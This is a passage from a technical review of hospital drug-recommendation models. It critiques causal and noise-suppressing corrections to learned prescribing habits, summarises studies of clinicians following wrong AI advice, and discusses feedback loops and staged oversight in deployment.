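The researchers also used a language model to judge each new answer against a list of problems and actions drawn from the clinician's feedback. The judge's scores for the same answer varied much less than the answers themselves, but it could still make the same mistake repeatedly. The feedback came from a review of gpt-oss-120b's answers, and the same model wrote the reference list. A different model would lose points for noticing a real problem that wasn't on the list, which may have contributed to gpt-oss-120b ranking first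 among the four models compared.

An automatic judge can still help compare versions of a recommender between clinical reviews. The developer should first measure how often the judge agrees with blinded pharmacists, separately for each kind of harm, and repeat the check whenever the model changes. Cases with many drugs need particular attention because, in the NHS study, the average score based on the clinician's judgments fell from 0.83 for patients on four or fewer medications to 0.65 for those on 15 or more, and hospital recommenders routinely propose more than 20.

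## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

Once clinicians have identified a harmful prescribing habit, a developer can change how the model processes the records, change what it learns to predict, or restrict its recommendations afterwards. Most published corrections change only the processing. They use ideas from causal inference, which tries to separate causes from coincidences, or from methods that suppress noise. The models still learn to reproduce recorded prescriptions, so they can unlearn only some habits.

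### Adjusting for an unrecorded illness

Sun, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased, Longitudinal and Coordinated Drug Recommendation through Multi-Visit Clinic Records*, start from the fact that records often leave out part of a patient's illness. Their model, DrugRec, treats the missing part as a confounder of symptoms and prescriptions, and corrects for it with front-door adjustment. This method estimates the effect of one variable on another by following it through a recorded step in between. In its simplest form,

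P(*y* | do(*s*)) = Σᵣ P(*r* | *s*) Σₛ′ P(*y* | *r*, *s*′) P(*s*′).

Here *s* is the symptom, *y* is the prescription and *r* is the step between them. The term do(*s*) means setting the symptom instead of observing it, and *s*′ runs over all the symptoms in the population. In DrugRec, *r* stands for the diagnoses, the procedures and a summary of the visit.

In an invented example, 40% of patients have a fever, and doctors diagnose pneumonia in 60% of those who do. The table shows the share of patients who receive an antibiotic.

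| | Fever | No fever |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia diagnosed | 90% | 70% |
| No pneumonia diagnosed | 40% | 10% |

Among patients with a fever, 70% receive the antibiotic (0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40%). The formula first averages each row over the whole population, which gives 78% with the diagnosis and 22% without it. It then weights these averages by how often a fever leads to the diagnosis, which gives 55.6% (0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 22%). The method attributes the 14-point difference to an unrecorded illness that causes both fevers and prescriptions.

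This is correct only if the fever affects prescribing solely through the recorded diagnosis, the unrecorded illness has no direct influence on the diagnosis, and nothing else unrecorded influences both the diagnosis and the prescription. All three conditions are doubtful in a hospital. Doctors often start an antibiotic because of a fever, before they have a diagnosis. A hidden lung disease can make a diagnosis of pneumonia more likely. The ward can influence both the procedures patients undergo and the drugs they receive, which is how many order sets work.

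Even if the conditions held, the result would describe how a symptom changes what doctors at this hospital prescribe, not whether the prescription helps.

On MIMIC-III, adding symptoms from the clinical notes raised DrugRec's Jaccard score from 0.5092 to 0.5142. Causal adjustment within a single visit raised it to 0.5167, and including earlier visits raised it to 0.5220. Each score has a standard deviation of about 0.004, so the 0.0025 gain from the single-visit adjustment is weak evidence that the adjustment helps.

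### Linking each drug to a single diagnosis

A co-occurrence table links every drug in a visit to every diagnosis in that visit. Suppose many patients have diabetes, kidney disease caused by the diabetes, and anaemia caused by the kidney disease. They receive insulin for the diabetes and erythropoietin for the anaemia. A model that relies on co-occurrence may then recommend erythropoietin to a patient who has diabetes and kidney disease but no anaemia. *CausalMed* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to prevent this by linking each drug to the diagnosis or procedure that led to its prescription. *CIDGMed* takes the same approach.

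Both models start with a causal discovery algorithm. It compares possible diagrams of arrows between codes and looks for the one with the best score,

score = Σᵢ *f*(*Xᵢ*, parents of *Xᵢ*),

where each *Xᵢ* is a diagnosis, procedure or drug, its parents are the codes with arrows pointing to it, and *f* measures how well they predict it. A regression then estimates how strongly each diagnosis or procedure affects the use of each drug. The models use these estimates in place of co-occurrence counts.

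To interpret the arrows as causes, a developer usually has to assume that the records include every common cause, but they rarely include order sets. Several diagrams can also fit the same records equally well. With only two codes, for instance, an arrow from A to B fits as well as an arrow from B to A.

A more basic difficulty is that habit can cause prescriptions. If a hospital's order set for ventilated patients includes a mouthwash, putting a patient on a ventilator causes an order for mouthwash. Even a perfect causal analysis of prescribing would keep this link. It could remove drugs that merely coincide with ventilation, but it could not separate clinical reasons from order sets, because both cause orders.

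Both papers also describe their estimates as the effects of drugs on diseases. Neither regression uses data on whether patients got better, so the estimates can only describe how diagnoses and procedures affect prescribing.

*CIDGMed* illustrates the method with a patient from MIMIC-III. Co-occurrence linked a drug class called "other mineral supplements" to three diagnoses and a procedure, while the causal analysis kept only the link to B-complex deficiency. That link isn't clearly right, though it is easier to interpret than all four, because minerals don't replace missing B vitamins. Malnutrition and heavy drinking can cause shortages of both, so the remaining link may itself come from a shared cause. A pharmacist would need the patient's mineral levels to judge whether the supplement was appropriate.

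CIDGMed also uses its estimates to adjust the model's final probabilities. For each drug, it finds the largest estimated effect of any code in the patient's record. It raises the drug's probability if this effect is at least 0.97, lowers it if the effect is below 0.90, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. The mineral supplement's largest effect fell between the cutoffs, so the correction did not change its probability. The developers chose the cutoffs by trying values from 0.5 to 1 and comparing the model's performance, so they don't mark a natural boundary between causes and coincidences.

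This adjustment produces most of CIDGMed's gain in accuracy. Without it, the Jaccard score on MIMIC-III falls from 0.5526 to 0.5357. But the gain needs no causal explanation, because the regression is a second model of the same hospital's prescribing, and two models together often predict better than one. If an order set adds a drug for nearly every ventilated patient, that drug could easily pass the upper cutoff, and the adjustment would then make CIDGMed even more likely to recommend it. CIDGMed also has a false-positive rate of 6.5%, or about seven recommended drugs per visit that are not in the patient's record. Its developers attribute such errors mainly to imbalanced training data, which leads the model to favour frequently prescribed drugs.

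CausalMed's results are also hard to credit to its causal links. Removing the links lowered its Jaccard score on MIMIC-III from 0.5389 to 0.5369. But CausalMed also weights each disease by whether it caused the patient's other diseases. Without this weighting, the model scored 0.5324 with the causal links and 0.5339 without them, so the links slightly lowered the score when used alone. The same happened on MIMIC-IV (0.4838 with the links, 0.4847 without). Li, Liang and colleagues nevertheless write that each component improves accuracy by itself.

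### Weighting codes and masking molecules

*CafeMed* uses the same discovery algorithm but reduces each code's effects to a single number, their average over all drugs:

τ̄ᵢ = (1/|*M*|) Σⱼ τᵢⱼ,

where τᵢⱼ is the effect of code *i* on drug *j* and |*M*| is the number of drugs. A small network turns this average into a set of weights *wᵢ*, and the model multiplies the code's vector by 1 + 0.5σ(*wᵢ*), where σ gives values between 0 and 1.

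Suppose diabetes has an effect of 0.8 on insulin, epilepsy has an effect of 0.8 on an antiepileptic, and neither affects any other drug. Their average effects across all drugs are equal, so the two diagnoses get the same weight even though they call for different drugs. This step therefore can't remove a spurious link to one drug while keeping a sound link to another. It also can't reduce a code's contribution to zero, because the multiplier always lies between 1 and 1.5. The formula includes no information about the patient, although the developers describe the weights as adapting to each patient.

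Removing these causal weights lowered CafeMed's Jaccard score on MIMIC-III from 0.5431 to 0.5402. Replacing CafeMed's other new component, which combines diagnoses, procedures and earlier drugs, lowered the score to 0.5342.

CRec, the model in *Revisiting drug recommendation from a causal perspective* (2025), works on the chemical structure of drugs. It splits each drug molecule's representation into causal and spurious parts, depending on the patient's condition, then removes the influence of the spurious part. According to Mesinovic and colleagues, it does this with a learned mask over the molecule's atoms. Such a mask could help when two drugs share a chemical ring unrelated to the diseases they treat. CRec improved the Jaccard score on MIMIC-III by 6.68%.

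*Integrating Drug Substructures and Longitudinal Electronic Health Records for Personalized Drug Recommendation* describes a similar model, SubRec, which selects the parts of a drug most relevant to the patient's condition. But masking atoms is poorly suited to correcting co-prescription patterns caused by order sets, because heparin and an acid suppressant can appear on the same order form without having any relevant chemistry in common.

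### Subtracting one attention map from another

GraphDiffMed, the model by Saxena and Shibata, treats unwanted patterns as noise. It calculates two attention maps (sets of weights over the patient's earlier visits) and subtracts part of one weighted sum from the other:

*C* = *C*₁ − λ*C*₂.

The model calculates λ, a number between 0 and 1, from the patient's current data. Suppose the first map gives a weight of 0.6 to a visit for pneumonia and 0.4 to a routine visit, while the second gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With λ = 0.5, subtracting half of the second map's weights from the first's leaves 0.45 for the pneumonia visit and only 0.05 for the routine visit.

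The model learns both maps by predicting recorded prescriptions, without labels showing which visits are noise. Subtraction may suppress random coincidences, because they don't help predict new prescriptions. But a pattern created by an order set does help predict prescriptions at the same hospital, so training rewards the model for keeping it.

The model applies the same subtraction within a visit, but there it has only one combined vector to attend to, so each attention map is a single weight that always equals 1. The subtraction can therefore shrink the whole vector but can't separate one diagnosis or drug from another.

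GraphDiffMed also adds a bias based on a list of known drug interactions. For each earlier visit, it pairs the drugs from that visit with those from the current one and calculates the share of pairs that are on the list. It multiplies this share by 0.1 and adds the result to the visit's attention score before converting the scores to weights. If the share is 5% for one earlier visit and 15% for another, the bias changes the ratio of their weights by about 1% (a factor of e^0.01). Saxena and Shibata acknowledge that the bias applies to whole visits and can't single out an individual drug pair.

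The full model raised the Jaccard score on MIMIC-III to 0.5577, from 0.5549 with an older form of attention. With about 22 recommended and 20 recorded drugs per visit, this is roughly one more matching drug in every 20 visits. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.003), but the data come from a single hospital. The DDI rate rose slightly, from 0.0711 to 0.0718.

The interaction bias contributed nothing to the gain in agreement. A version with the same inputs but no bias also scored 0.5577, with a DDI rate of 0.0724. The older version averaged 22.24 drugs per visit, slightly more than the full model's 22.10, which doesn't fit Saxena and Shibata's view that the older version recommended too few drugs.

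### Training on something other than past orders

Changing the training target is a more direct correction. Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, trained models on treatments that reviewers judged lifesaving. They argue that without chart review, "models can only learn to mimic the status quo".

For the study, trained reviewers read about 1,000 records from each of four US health systems. The records were of patients on general wards whom an early warning score had flagged as being at high risk of deterioration. The reviewers found a true deterioration in 2,480 cases and listed the treatments that would be lifesaving, including ones that a patient had died too soon to receive. The models predicted the need for ten types of treatment from about 50 kinds of measurement, such as age, vital signs and blood tests. Pulick and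 colleagues left past treatments out of the inputs, partly to keep current practice from influencing the predictions.

The models were trained on data from three health systems and tested on 622 patients at a fourth. Average accuracy, where 0.5 is chance, ranged from 0.866 for drugs that correct heart rhythm to 0.660 for anticoagulants.

The anticoagulant result shows how a companion drug can influence a model that has no drugs in its input. Heparin changes the result of a clotting test that was one of the inputs, so a model could predict a need for an anticoagulant by detecting that the patient was already on heparin. Among patients who had not received an anticoagulant in the previous 48 hours, accuracy fell to 0.585. Pulick and colleagues consider this kind of shortcut a likely contributor to the drop. The evidence is thin, because only 13 of these patients needed an anticoagulant. Untreated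 patients may also be harder to assess.

Chart review doesn't completely remove local habits from the labels. The reviewers could read which treatments doctors gave and how they explained them afterwards, which may have made those treatments look more necessary. The study also didn't train a comparison model on the same patients' actual orders, so it doesn't measure how much the new labels changed the recommendations. It didn't test whether the models improve patients' outcomes. Reviewers labeled 4,000 records for only ten broad treatments, while a typical recommender covers 100 or more drug classes.

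Patient outcomes are another possible target. MiranDa, for example, learns from recorded prescriptions and then uses predicted length of stay to adjust its recommendations. Differences in severity can make such a target misleading. Suppose half of 2,000 patients are severely ill. Doctors give a drug to 800 of them and to 200 of the others. It reduces the death rate from 25% to 20% in the severely ill and from 2.5% to 2% in the others. Of the 1,000 treated patients, 164 die, compared with 70 of the 1,000 untreated ones. The drug saves lives in both groups but appears to more than double the death rate. A developer can correct for this only if the records measure severity well.

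For some infections, laboratory results are a better training target for antibiotic recommenders than past prescriptions. A laboratory can grow bacteria from the patient and test which drugs stop them, including drugs the doctor did not prescribe. A model trained on these results learns which antibiotics are likely to work, regardless of what the hospital usually prescribes. But the results exist only for patients whose doctors sent a sample and whose bacteria grew. They also can't show whether a patient needed an antibiotic.

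Guidelines can supply labels for other drugs. For an acid suppressant, the label could be whether the patient meets the criteria for receiving one to prevent stress ulcers. But a model trained on these labels would also learn any mistakes in the criteria, and the clinician in the NHS evaluation rejected almost a third of the flags raised by simple rules. Clinicians should therefore check a sample of the labels before training.

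### Why a higher agreement score can't confirm a correction

The evaluation of most causal and noise-suppressing methods is weak because their developers judge them mainly by agreement with prescriptions from the hospital that supplied the training data. The table shows the results on MIMIC-III when developers removed or replaced one part of a model.

| Part under test | Jaccard without it | Jaccard with it | DDI rate without it | DDI rate with it |
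|---|---|---|---|---|
| CausalMed: links to single codes | 0.5369 | 0.5389 | 0.0734 | 0.0709 |
| CIDGMed: causal links instead of co-occurrence | 0.5484 | 0.5526 | 0.0689 | 0.0684 |
| CIDGMed: adjustment of final probabilities | 0.5357 | 0.5526 | 0.0672 | 0.0684 |
| CafeMed: causal weights | 0.5402 | 0.5431 | 0.0740 | 0.0708 |
| GraphDiffMed: subtraction and interaction bias | 0.5549 | 0.5577 | 0.0711 | 0.0718 |
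| DrugRec: interaction filter | 0.5240 | 0.5220 | 0.0774 | 0.0597 |

A correction that works perfectly could lower the Jaccard score. In the invented heparin example, the model that recommends an acid suppressant to every patient has an F1 of 0.90 for this drug at Hospital A, because 820 of the 1,000 patients have it on record. Even if all 300 patients who need the drug have it on record, a corrected model that recommends it to exactly those patients has a recall of only 300/820, or 0.37, and an F1 of 0.54. A developer choosing by F1 would keep the uncorrected model.

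DrugRec's interaction filter is a mild example from real data. It turns each listed interaction into a rule that the two drugs may not appear together. It then looks for a set of drugs that obeys the rules and gives preference to drugs with high probabilities. The filter reduced the average recommendation from about 24 drugs to 22 and cut the DDI rate by nearly a quarter, but the Jaccard score fell slightly. (A set that obeyed every rule would have a DDI rate of zero, so the filter presumably did not cover every listed pair.)

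The best reply to this objection is an experiment that replaces causal links with co-occurrence links. If causal links identify the right diagnosis for each drug, they should carry over better to new patients, particularly those with unusual combinations of diseases. Li, Liang and colleagues built a co-occurrence version of CausalMed that had lower Jaccard scores on both the training and validation sets. But that version also lacked the component that weights diseases, so the links may not explain the whole difference.

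The comparison in *CIDGMed* is cleaner because it changes only the links. Replacing co-occurrence links with causal ones raised the Jaccard score from 0.5484 to 0.5526 on MIMIC-III and from 0.4874 to 0.5019 on MIMIC-IV. This is reasonable evidence that causal links predict prescriptions better, but it doesn't show that the model no longer reproduces the hospital's prescribing habits, because the test patients were treated under the same habits. A more demanding test would use only patients whose combination of diagnoses never appeared in training, and then patients at another hospital.

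Mesinovic and colleagues warn of "causal-washing", in which researchers adopt causal terms without rigorous evidence. They distinguish designs inspired by causal ideas from validated causal discoveries. On the published evidence, DrugRec, CausalMed, CIDGMed, CafeMed and CRec all belong in the first group. These models may still be useful, but a buyer shouldn't accept the word "causal" as proof that a model ignores order sets.

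### Testing whether the habit has gone

Before retraining, the auditor should list the doubtful drug pairs that the correction should remove and some justified pairs that it should keep. The auditor then repeats the companion-drug edits on the original and corrected models. Suppose heparin multiplies the odds of an acid suppressant by 7 in the original model and by 1.2 in the corrected one, while furosemide multiplies the odds of potassium by 5 in the original and by 4.8 in the corrected one. The correction has largely removed the association that came from prescribing habit and kept the one with a pharmacological reason. If both effects had fallen to 1.2, the corrected model might fail to recommend potassium for patients who need it.

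The developer should train each version several times with different random starting points, since the effect of a companion drug can vary between runs. The auditor also has to check whether the corrected model now relies on a proxy for heparin, such as the clotting test or the procedure code for ventilation.

Clinicians may disagree about whether a link in real data is spurious, so the developer can plant one that is known to be. For example, the developer could invent a drug code and add it to the training prescriptions of a random 80% of patients who had a certain procedure. No patient needs this drug, so a successful correction should stop the model from recommending it. If the test records contain the same planted orders, measuring agreement with them would give a higher score to a model that still recommends the drug.

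A correction that learns only from recorded orders may well fail this test, because the planted drug looks like a treatment that doctors usually give after the procedure. Removing it requires outside information, such as an order-set log, a guideline or a clinician's judgment. Failure is a strong reason to look for another correction, but passing doesn't prove that the correction will work on real prescribing habits, which are less regular than planted ones.

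The right correction depends on where the pattern came from. If the data processing gave one tablet two codes, the developer should fix the processing and retrain. If an order set caused the pattern and the hospital logs which orders came from it, clinicians can review only those orders and remove the unnecessary ones from the training labels, which takes far less work than reviewing every record. If a drug pair is dangerous, a fixed rule against it is the quickest protection, and safety-constrained decoding can enforce the rule without retraining.

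Adding more data is riskier. Training on local records can introduce prescribing habits that a model trained elsewhere lacked, as may have happened with opioids in the Taiwan–Boston hybrid. Synthetic patients like GenRxR's can make a coincidental pattern more common in the training data. Discarding weak co-occurrence links, as HiRef does, may remove sound links along with spurious ones.

Whichever correction the developer chooses, pharmacists should repeat the blinded review with the original and corrected models. They should count the needed drugs that the corrected model newly omits as well as the needless drugs it no longer recommends. The table lists a more specific test for each correction.

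| Correction | What it needs | Result that would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Front-door adjustment (DrugRec) | Recorded steps that carry the symptom's whole effect on prescribing, with no unrecorded causes that distort them | The method recovers a known effect in simulated records with a hidden illness |
| Links to single diagnoses or procedures (CausalMed, CIDGMed) | Records of all common causes, including order-set use | Removing an indication lowers the score of the drug it justifies, and removing an unrelated code does not |
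| Causal weights for codes (CafeMed) | The same records, and a way to keep the effects on different drugs separate | Doubtful companion drugs lose their influence, and justified ones keep it |
| Molecular masks (CRec) | Accurate drug structures and enough patients with each condition | The model separates drugs with similar structures and different uses |
| Attention subtraction (GraphDiffMed) | Unwanted patterns that don't help to predict prescriptions | The model stops recommending a planted drug |
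| Chart-review labels | Trained reviewers and full clinical notes | Blinded pharmacists at another hospital find fewer errors than with a model trained on orders |
| Outcome labels | Good measures of severity, or data from randomised trials | Patients do better in a randomised trial of the recommendations |
| Laboratory labels for antibiotics | Bacterial samples from patients like those who will use the system | The recommended antibiotics work against bacteria from later patients and other hospitals |
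| Guideline labels | Criteria that a computer can check against the record | Clinicians agree with the labels and with recommendations for new patients |
| Fixed safety rules | Rules written by pharmacists, and reliable data on allergies and organ function | Forbidden combinations disappear without an increase in harmful omissions |

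## Deciding on clinical use and supervising it

Even a corrected model can cause harm if clinicians accept its poor suggestions. Their orders then enter the hospital's records, and a developer may train the next version on them. Before approving a recommender, a hospital has to find out how its clinicians respond to the model's mistakes, and keep checking after launch.

### What hospitals use now

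GAMENet, COGNet, EviDrug and similar models are research systems. Their developers tested them on stored records, not on patients whose clinicians could see the recommendations. *ClinicNet* describes a research model somewhat closer to routine hospital practice. The model learned from past orders at Stanford and predicts the drugs, procedures and consultations that a clinician will order next. It can also direct clinicians to existing order sets that they often overlook. This could save them time, but heavier use of order sets would strengthen the co-prescription patterns in the hospital's records.

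The closest commercial product is Best Care Choices for My Patient, from Epic, a US company that sells EHR software. It draws on Cosmos, a database that health systems using Epic's software build together. In October 2022, Epic's *‘Best Care’ Will Use Real-World Data from Cosmos for Clinical Decision Support* (2022) announced a pilot that would begin with high blood pressure. A year later, Epic's *Overview of Cosmos* (2023) listed medication choice among the decisions the tool would support. Epic now lists the tool among features recently released or still in development. Epic reports that Cosmos covers 2,336 hospitals and 310 million patients, but those figures don't show how many clinicians use the tool.

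Epic's Best Care Choices shows clinicians how similar patients responded to the treatments they are considering. Because it compares outcomes, it doesn't recommend a drug merely because doctors often prescribe it with another. But the other drugs patients take can still distort the comparison. Suppose two blood pressure drugs work equally well, and that with either one, 70% of patients reach their target if they also take a diuretic and 50% if they don't. If 60% of patients on the first drug take a diuretic but only 20% of those on the second do, 62% of patients on the first drug will reach their target, compared with 54% on the second, so the first will wrongly look better. A larger database would make these percentages more precise but wouldn't remove the bias. Buyers should ask how Epic chooses similar patients and whether it adjusts for their other drugs.

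There appears to be no published case of patient harm traced to a co-prescription pattern that a model learned. This is only weak reassurance, since few such models are in use and the harm would be hard to recognise. If a patient develops an infection after taking an unnecessary acid suppressant, the record shows that a clinician ordered a common drug. Tracing the order to a model would require a log of what the model suggested and a test of why it suggested that drug.

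### The OrderRex trial

In a randomised trial, researchers at Stanford have tested OrderRex, a recommender built directly on co-occurrence. It works like an online shop's suggestions, telling doctors that others who ordered A also ordered B. It covers laboratory tests and other orders as well as drugs. Atlas of Science's *OrderRex*, a summary of an earlier study, raises the concern that past practice may reflect "the wisdom of the crowd or the tyranny of the mob".

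In the trial, 43 physicians entered orders for five simulated patients. The researchers randomly assigned cases to an ordering screen with or without the recommender, in a 3:2 ratio. A panel of clinicians then scored how appropriate the orders were.

The average score per order was 0.11 points lower with the recommender (95% interval from 0.41 lower to 0.20 higher), so the trial found no clear effect on appropriateness. Physicians with the recommender placed about 9% more orders (a median of 16 per case, compared with 15) and took about as long over each case. According to Stanford Health Care, they used its suggestions in 98% of the cases where it was available, and its suggestions matched their needs more often than manual search results did. About 95% of participants agreed that it would be useful in their work.

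This is good evidence that physicians will use such a tool and can find orders with it. The 98% figure counts any case in which a physician used at least one suggestion, so it doesn't mean that physicians accepted nearly every suggestion. The extra orders also matter, because if one order in ten is inappropriate with or without the recommender, a physician who places more orders places more inappropriate ones, even though the average score stays the same.

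The trial can't show what would happen to real patients, because nobody received the drugs and simulated cases leave out the interruptions and incomplete records of a hospital ward. Five cases can test only a few co-prescription habits, and an average over all orders can hide one dangerous drug. The panel's judgement may also reflect prescribing habits its members share with the doctors whose orders trained the model.

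A trial aimed at this failure would include patients on heparin who don't need an acid suppressant but for whom the recommender suggests one. Its main outcome would be how many more physicians order the unnecessary drug when they see the suggestion.

### How often clinicians follow wrong drug advice

No trial has tested that exact situation, but in several trials clinicians received other kinds of wrong treatment advice. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward. The doctors examined a mannequin with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a recommendation they believed came from an AI system. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, which the researchers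 had written.

The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting cases where they asked for a senior opinion. They also stopped 29% of the safe ones. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but didn't spend more time on the explanations or return to the patient's chart.

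These figures probably overstate how well doctors would catch a co-prescription pattern that a recommender has learned. The unsafe doses were extreme, and an acid suppressant at the normal dose would look much less alarming. The doctors also had no time pressure and had already written down their own plan.

Clinicians chose worse drugs in an online experiment when the advice they received contained ordinary mistakes. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 US clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. Five specialists had scored each drug from 0 for a poor choice to 1 for the best. Clinicians averaged 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with good advice and 0.299 with bad advice. The loss from bad advice was statistically significant, but the gain from good advice was not.

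Bad advice was most harmful when the screen listed the parts of the patient's history that had supposedly led to it, which brought the average down to 0.262. The reported results don't include how often clinicians overall chose the bad drug. Among clinicians unfamiliar with machine learning, 34% of choices matched the model's recommendation, compared with 5% among those who said they were extremely familiar with it. However, the most familiar clinicians tended to choose worse drugs.

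*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* reports a more reassuring result. In this randomised study, 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals decided whether fictional patients could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics, with or without AI advice. The clinicians could identify and ignore incorrect advice, and many decisions were the same in both groups. Where the advice affected decisions, it made clinicians less likely to switch patients to oral antibiotics. They opened the system's explanations only 9% of the time.

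Citing evidence can make a system's mistakes more persuasive. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians dermatology questions, including some about treatment. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer in 15 of 23 cases where a source seemed to support the model, compared with 2 of 25 where none did.

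Other recent studies found that clinicians often accept wrong advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot with mostly nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones. Training may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received flawed suggestions from ChatGPT still scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free ones.

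Acceptance figures need a comparison group, because doctors can make the same mistake as a model without seeing its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* is unusual in including one. Doctors' first diagnosis matched the system's incorrect suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when they saw it, and in 19 of 47 (40%) when it was generated but not displayed. The difference was not statistically significant. A hospital that looked only at the first figure would overestimate how much the suggestions influenced doctors.

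The results vary too much to give a single rate at which clinicians follow wrong drug advice. Clinicians probably catch a dangerous dose more often than an unnecessary routine drug, so a hospital should not rely on them to filter out prescribing habits the recommender has learned. It can measure the risk beforehand by giving its own clinicians simulated cases that include the drug pairs found in the audit.

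### How accepted recommendations become training data

When a clinician accepts a recommendation, the order looks like any other in the record. If the developer later retrains the model on these records, the training data will include the model's own suggestions that clinicians accepted.

Suppose again that 300 of every 1,000 heparin patients need an acid suppressant and that a model recommends it for every heparin patient. Before launch, this hospital's clinicians gave the drug to 600 of their 1,000 heparin patients each year, including all 300 who needed it. After launch, they accept the suggestion for a quarter of the other 400, which raises the total to 700.

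What happens next depends on the clinicians. If their own judgement doesn't change, the total stays at 700. But they may come to regard last year's practice as normal and again accept the suggestion for a quarter of the remaining patients. The share of patients who receive the drug, *x*, then changes each year according to

*x*(next year) = *x* + 0.25 × (1 − *x*).

| Records | Patients given the drug | Given it without needing it | Model's precision |
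|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | 600 | 300 | 60% |
| First year of use | 700 | 400 | 70% |
| Second year | 775 | 475 | 78% |
| Third year | 831 | 531 | 83% |

The model makes the same 1,000 recommendations every year, and the same 300 patients need the drug. Its precision improves only because clinicians increasingly order what it recommends. Retraining also makes the prescribing habit harder to remove. If the model's score for the drug follows the drug's share in the records, it rises from 0.60 to 0.83, much further above a recommendation threshold of 0.5.

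If clinicians reject the suggestion often enough, and prescribe the drug less as a result, retraining will lower the score instead of raising it. No study has yet measured how strong either effect is for a medication recommender used in hospitals.

An experiment by Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, shows how a mistake can produce evidence that seems to support it. They asked 105 doctors to treat a series of 60 fictional patients for an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were false, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The doctors could have discovered this, since they saw whether each patient recovered.

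The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. At those rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would recover, only because more of the first group received treatment. A model trained on these records could learn both that doctors treat the first group more often and that patients in that group do better. The doctors also rated the drug as more effective in that group. In a second experiment, the drug didn't work at all, and the doctors failed to recognise this.

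Logging the suggestions helps, but it doesn't identify the orders that the model caused. In the first year of the heparin example, 700 patients have both a suggestion and an order for an acid suppressant, and clinicians would have ordered one for 600 of them anyway. If the developer deleted all 700 from the training data, the model would learn that patients on heparin never receive an acid suppressant.

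A better method is to hide optional suggestions for a random tenth of patients. In the first year, about 60% of these patients would receive the drug, compared with 70% of the others, and the difference measures the model's immediate influence. Hiding suggestions can be ethical when nobody knows whether they help, but a hospital shouldn't hide warnings about allergies or dangerous combinations. The comparison misses gradual changes in clinicians' own judgement, because these affect both groups. Detecting them requires a record of the hospital's prescribing from before the launch. Labels from chart review or guidelines are safer for retraining than raw orders.

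### Ageing order patterns

Order patterns go out of date, so a hospital can't avoid the feedback loop by never retraining its recommender. In *Decaying relevance of clinical data towards future decisions in data-driven inpatient clinical order sets*, Chen, Alagappan and colleagues (2017) used an OrderRex-style co-occurrence recommender to predict admission orders in 2013. Training on one month of data from 2012 gave better predictions than training on twelve months from 2009 (precision 27% vs. 22%, recall 52% vs. 43%).

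Using all the data from 2009 to 2012 was no better than using 2012 alone, unless the researchers gave older records less weight. The weighting that worked had a half-life of about four months, so a year-old record counted an eighth as much as a new one. This half-life describes how quickly orders became less useful for predicting later orders at one hospital, not how quickly medical knowledge becomes outdated. A new order set or a change of supplier can suddenly alter orders without any new medical evidence.

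Older prescribing patterns can cause harm by leading a model to keep recommending a drug that guidelines no longer support, or to leave out its replacement. Giving recent records more weight reduces this problem, but those are also the records the model has influenced most. It is therefore sensible to retrain when there is a specific reason, such as a new guideline or a change in the stock list, and to repeat the companion-drug tests on every new version before it replaces the old one.

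### A silent trial and a restricted drug list

Supervision should begin with a silent trial, in which the model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its recommendations. Pharmacists review a sample of these, using the same blinded method as before. The trial also tests whether the information the model needs exists when a doctor is prescribing, which can be hard to tell from stored records. For instance, diagnosis codes for the current visit usually don't exist yet, and the model's accuracy may fall sharply without them.

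The silent trial should last long enough to include weekends, staff changes and enough patients for each drug whose recommendations the hospital plans to release. To provide a baseline for later monitoring, the hospital should record during the trial how often clinicians prescribe each doubtful drug pair, how many drugs patients receive and how often pharmacists correct orders.

The initial release should cover a short list of drugs. Each should have an indication that staff can check in the record, enough patients in the training data, and limited potential for harm if given unnecessarily. Anticoagulants, insulin and opioids are poor candidates. Even a fairly harmless drug should stay off the list if its score depends strongly on a companion drug, until the developer has corrected the model.

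The list should apply to removals too, so the screen should state which drugs the model covers and leave the patient's other prescriptions unchanged.

### Staged oversight in Utah

Oversight can loosen in stages, as it does in a Utah pilot that began in October 2026 and lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

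Unlike a hospital recommender, the pilot system treats one skin condition with a short list of topical drugs, so it has little opportunity to learn a hospital's co-prescription habits. It also issues the prescription itself instead of advising a clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the pilot's length at 12 months from launch. It relaxes certain state rules for the company and states that this is not an endorsement of the technology.

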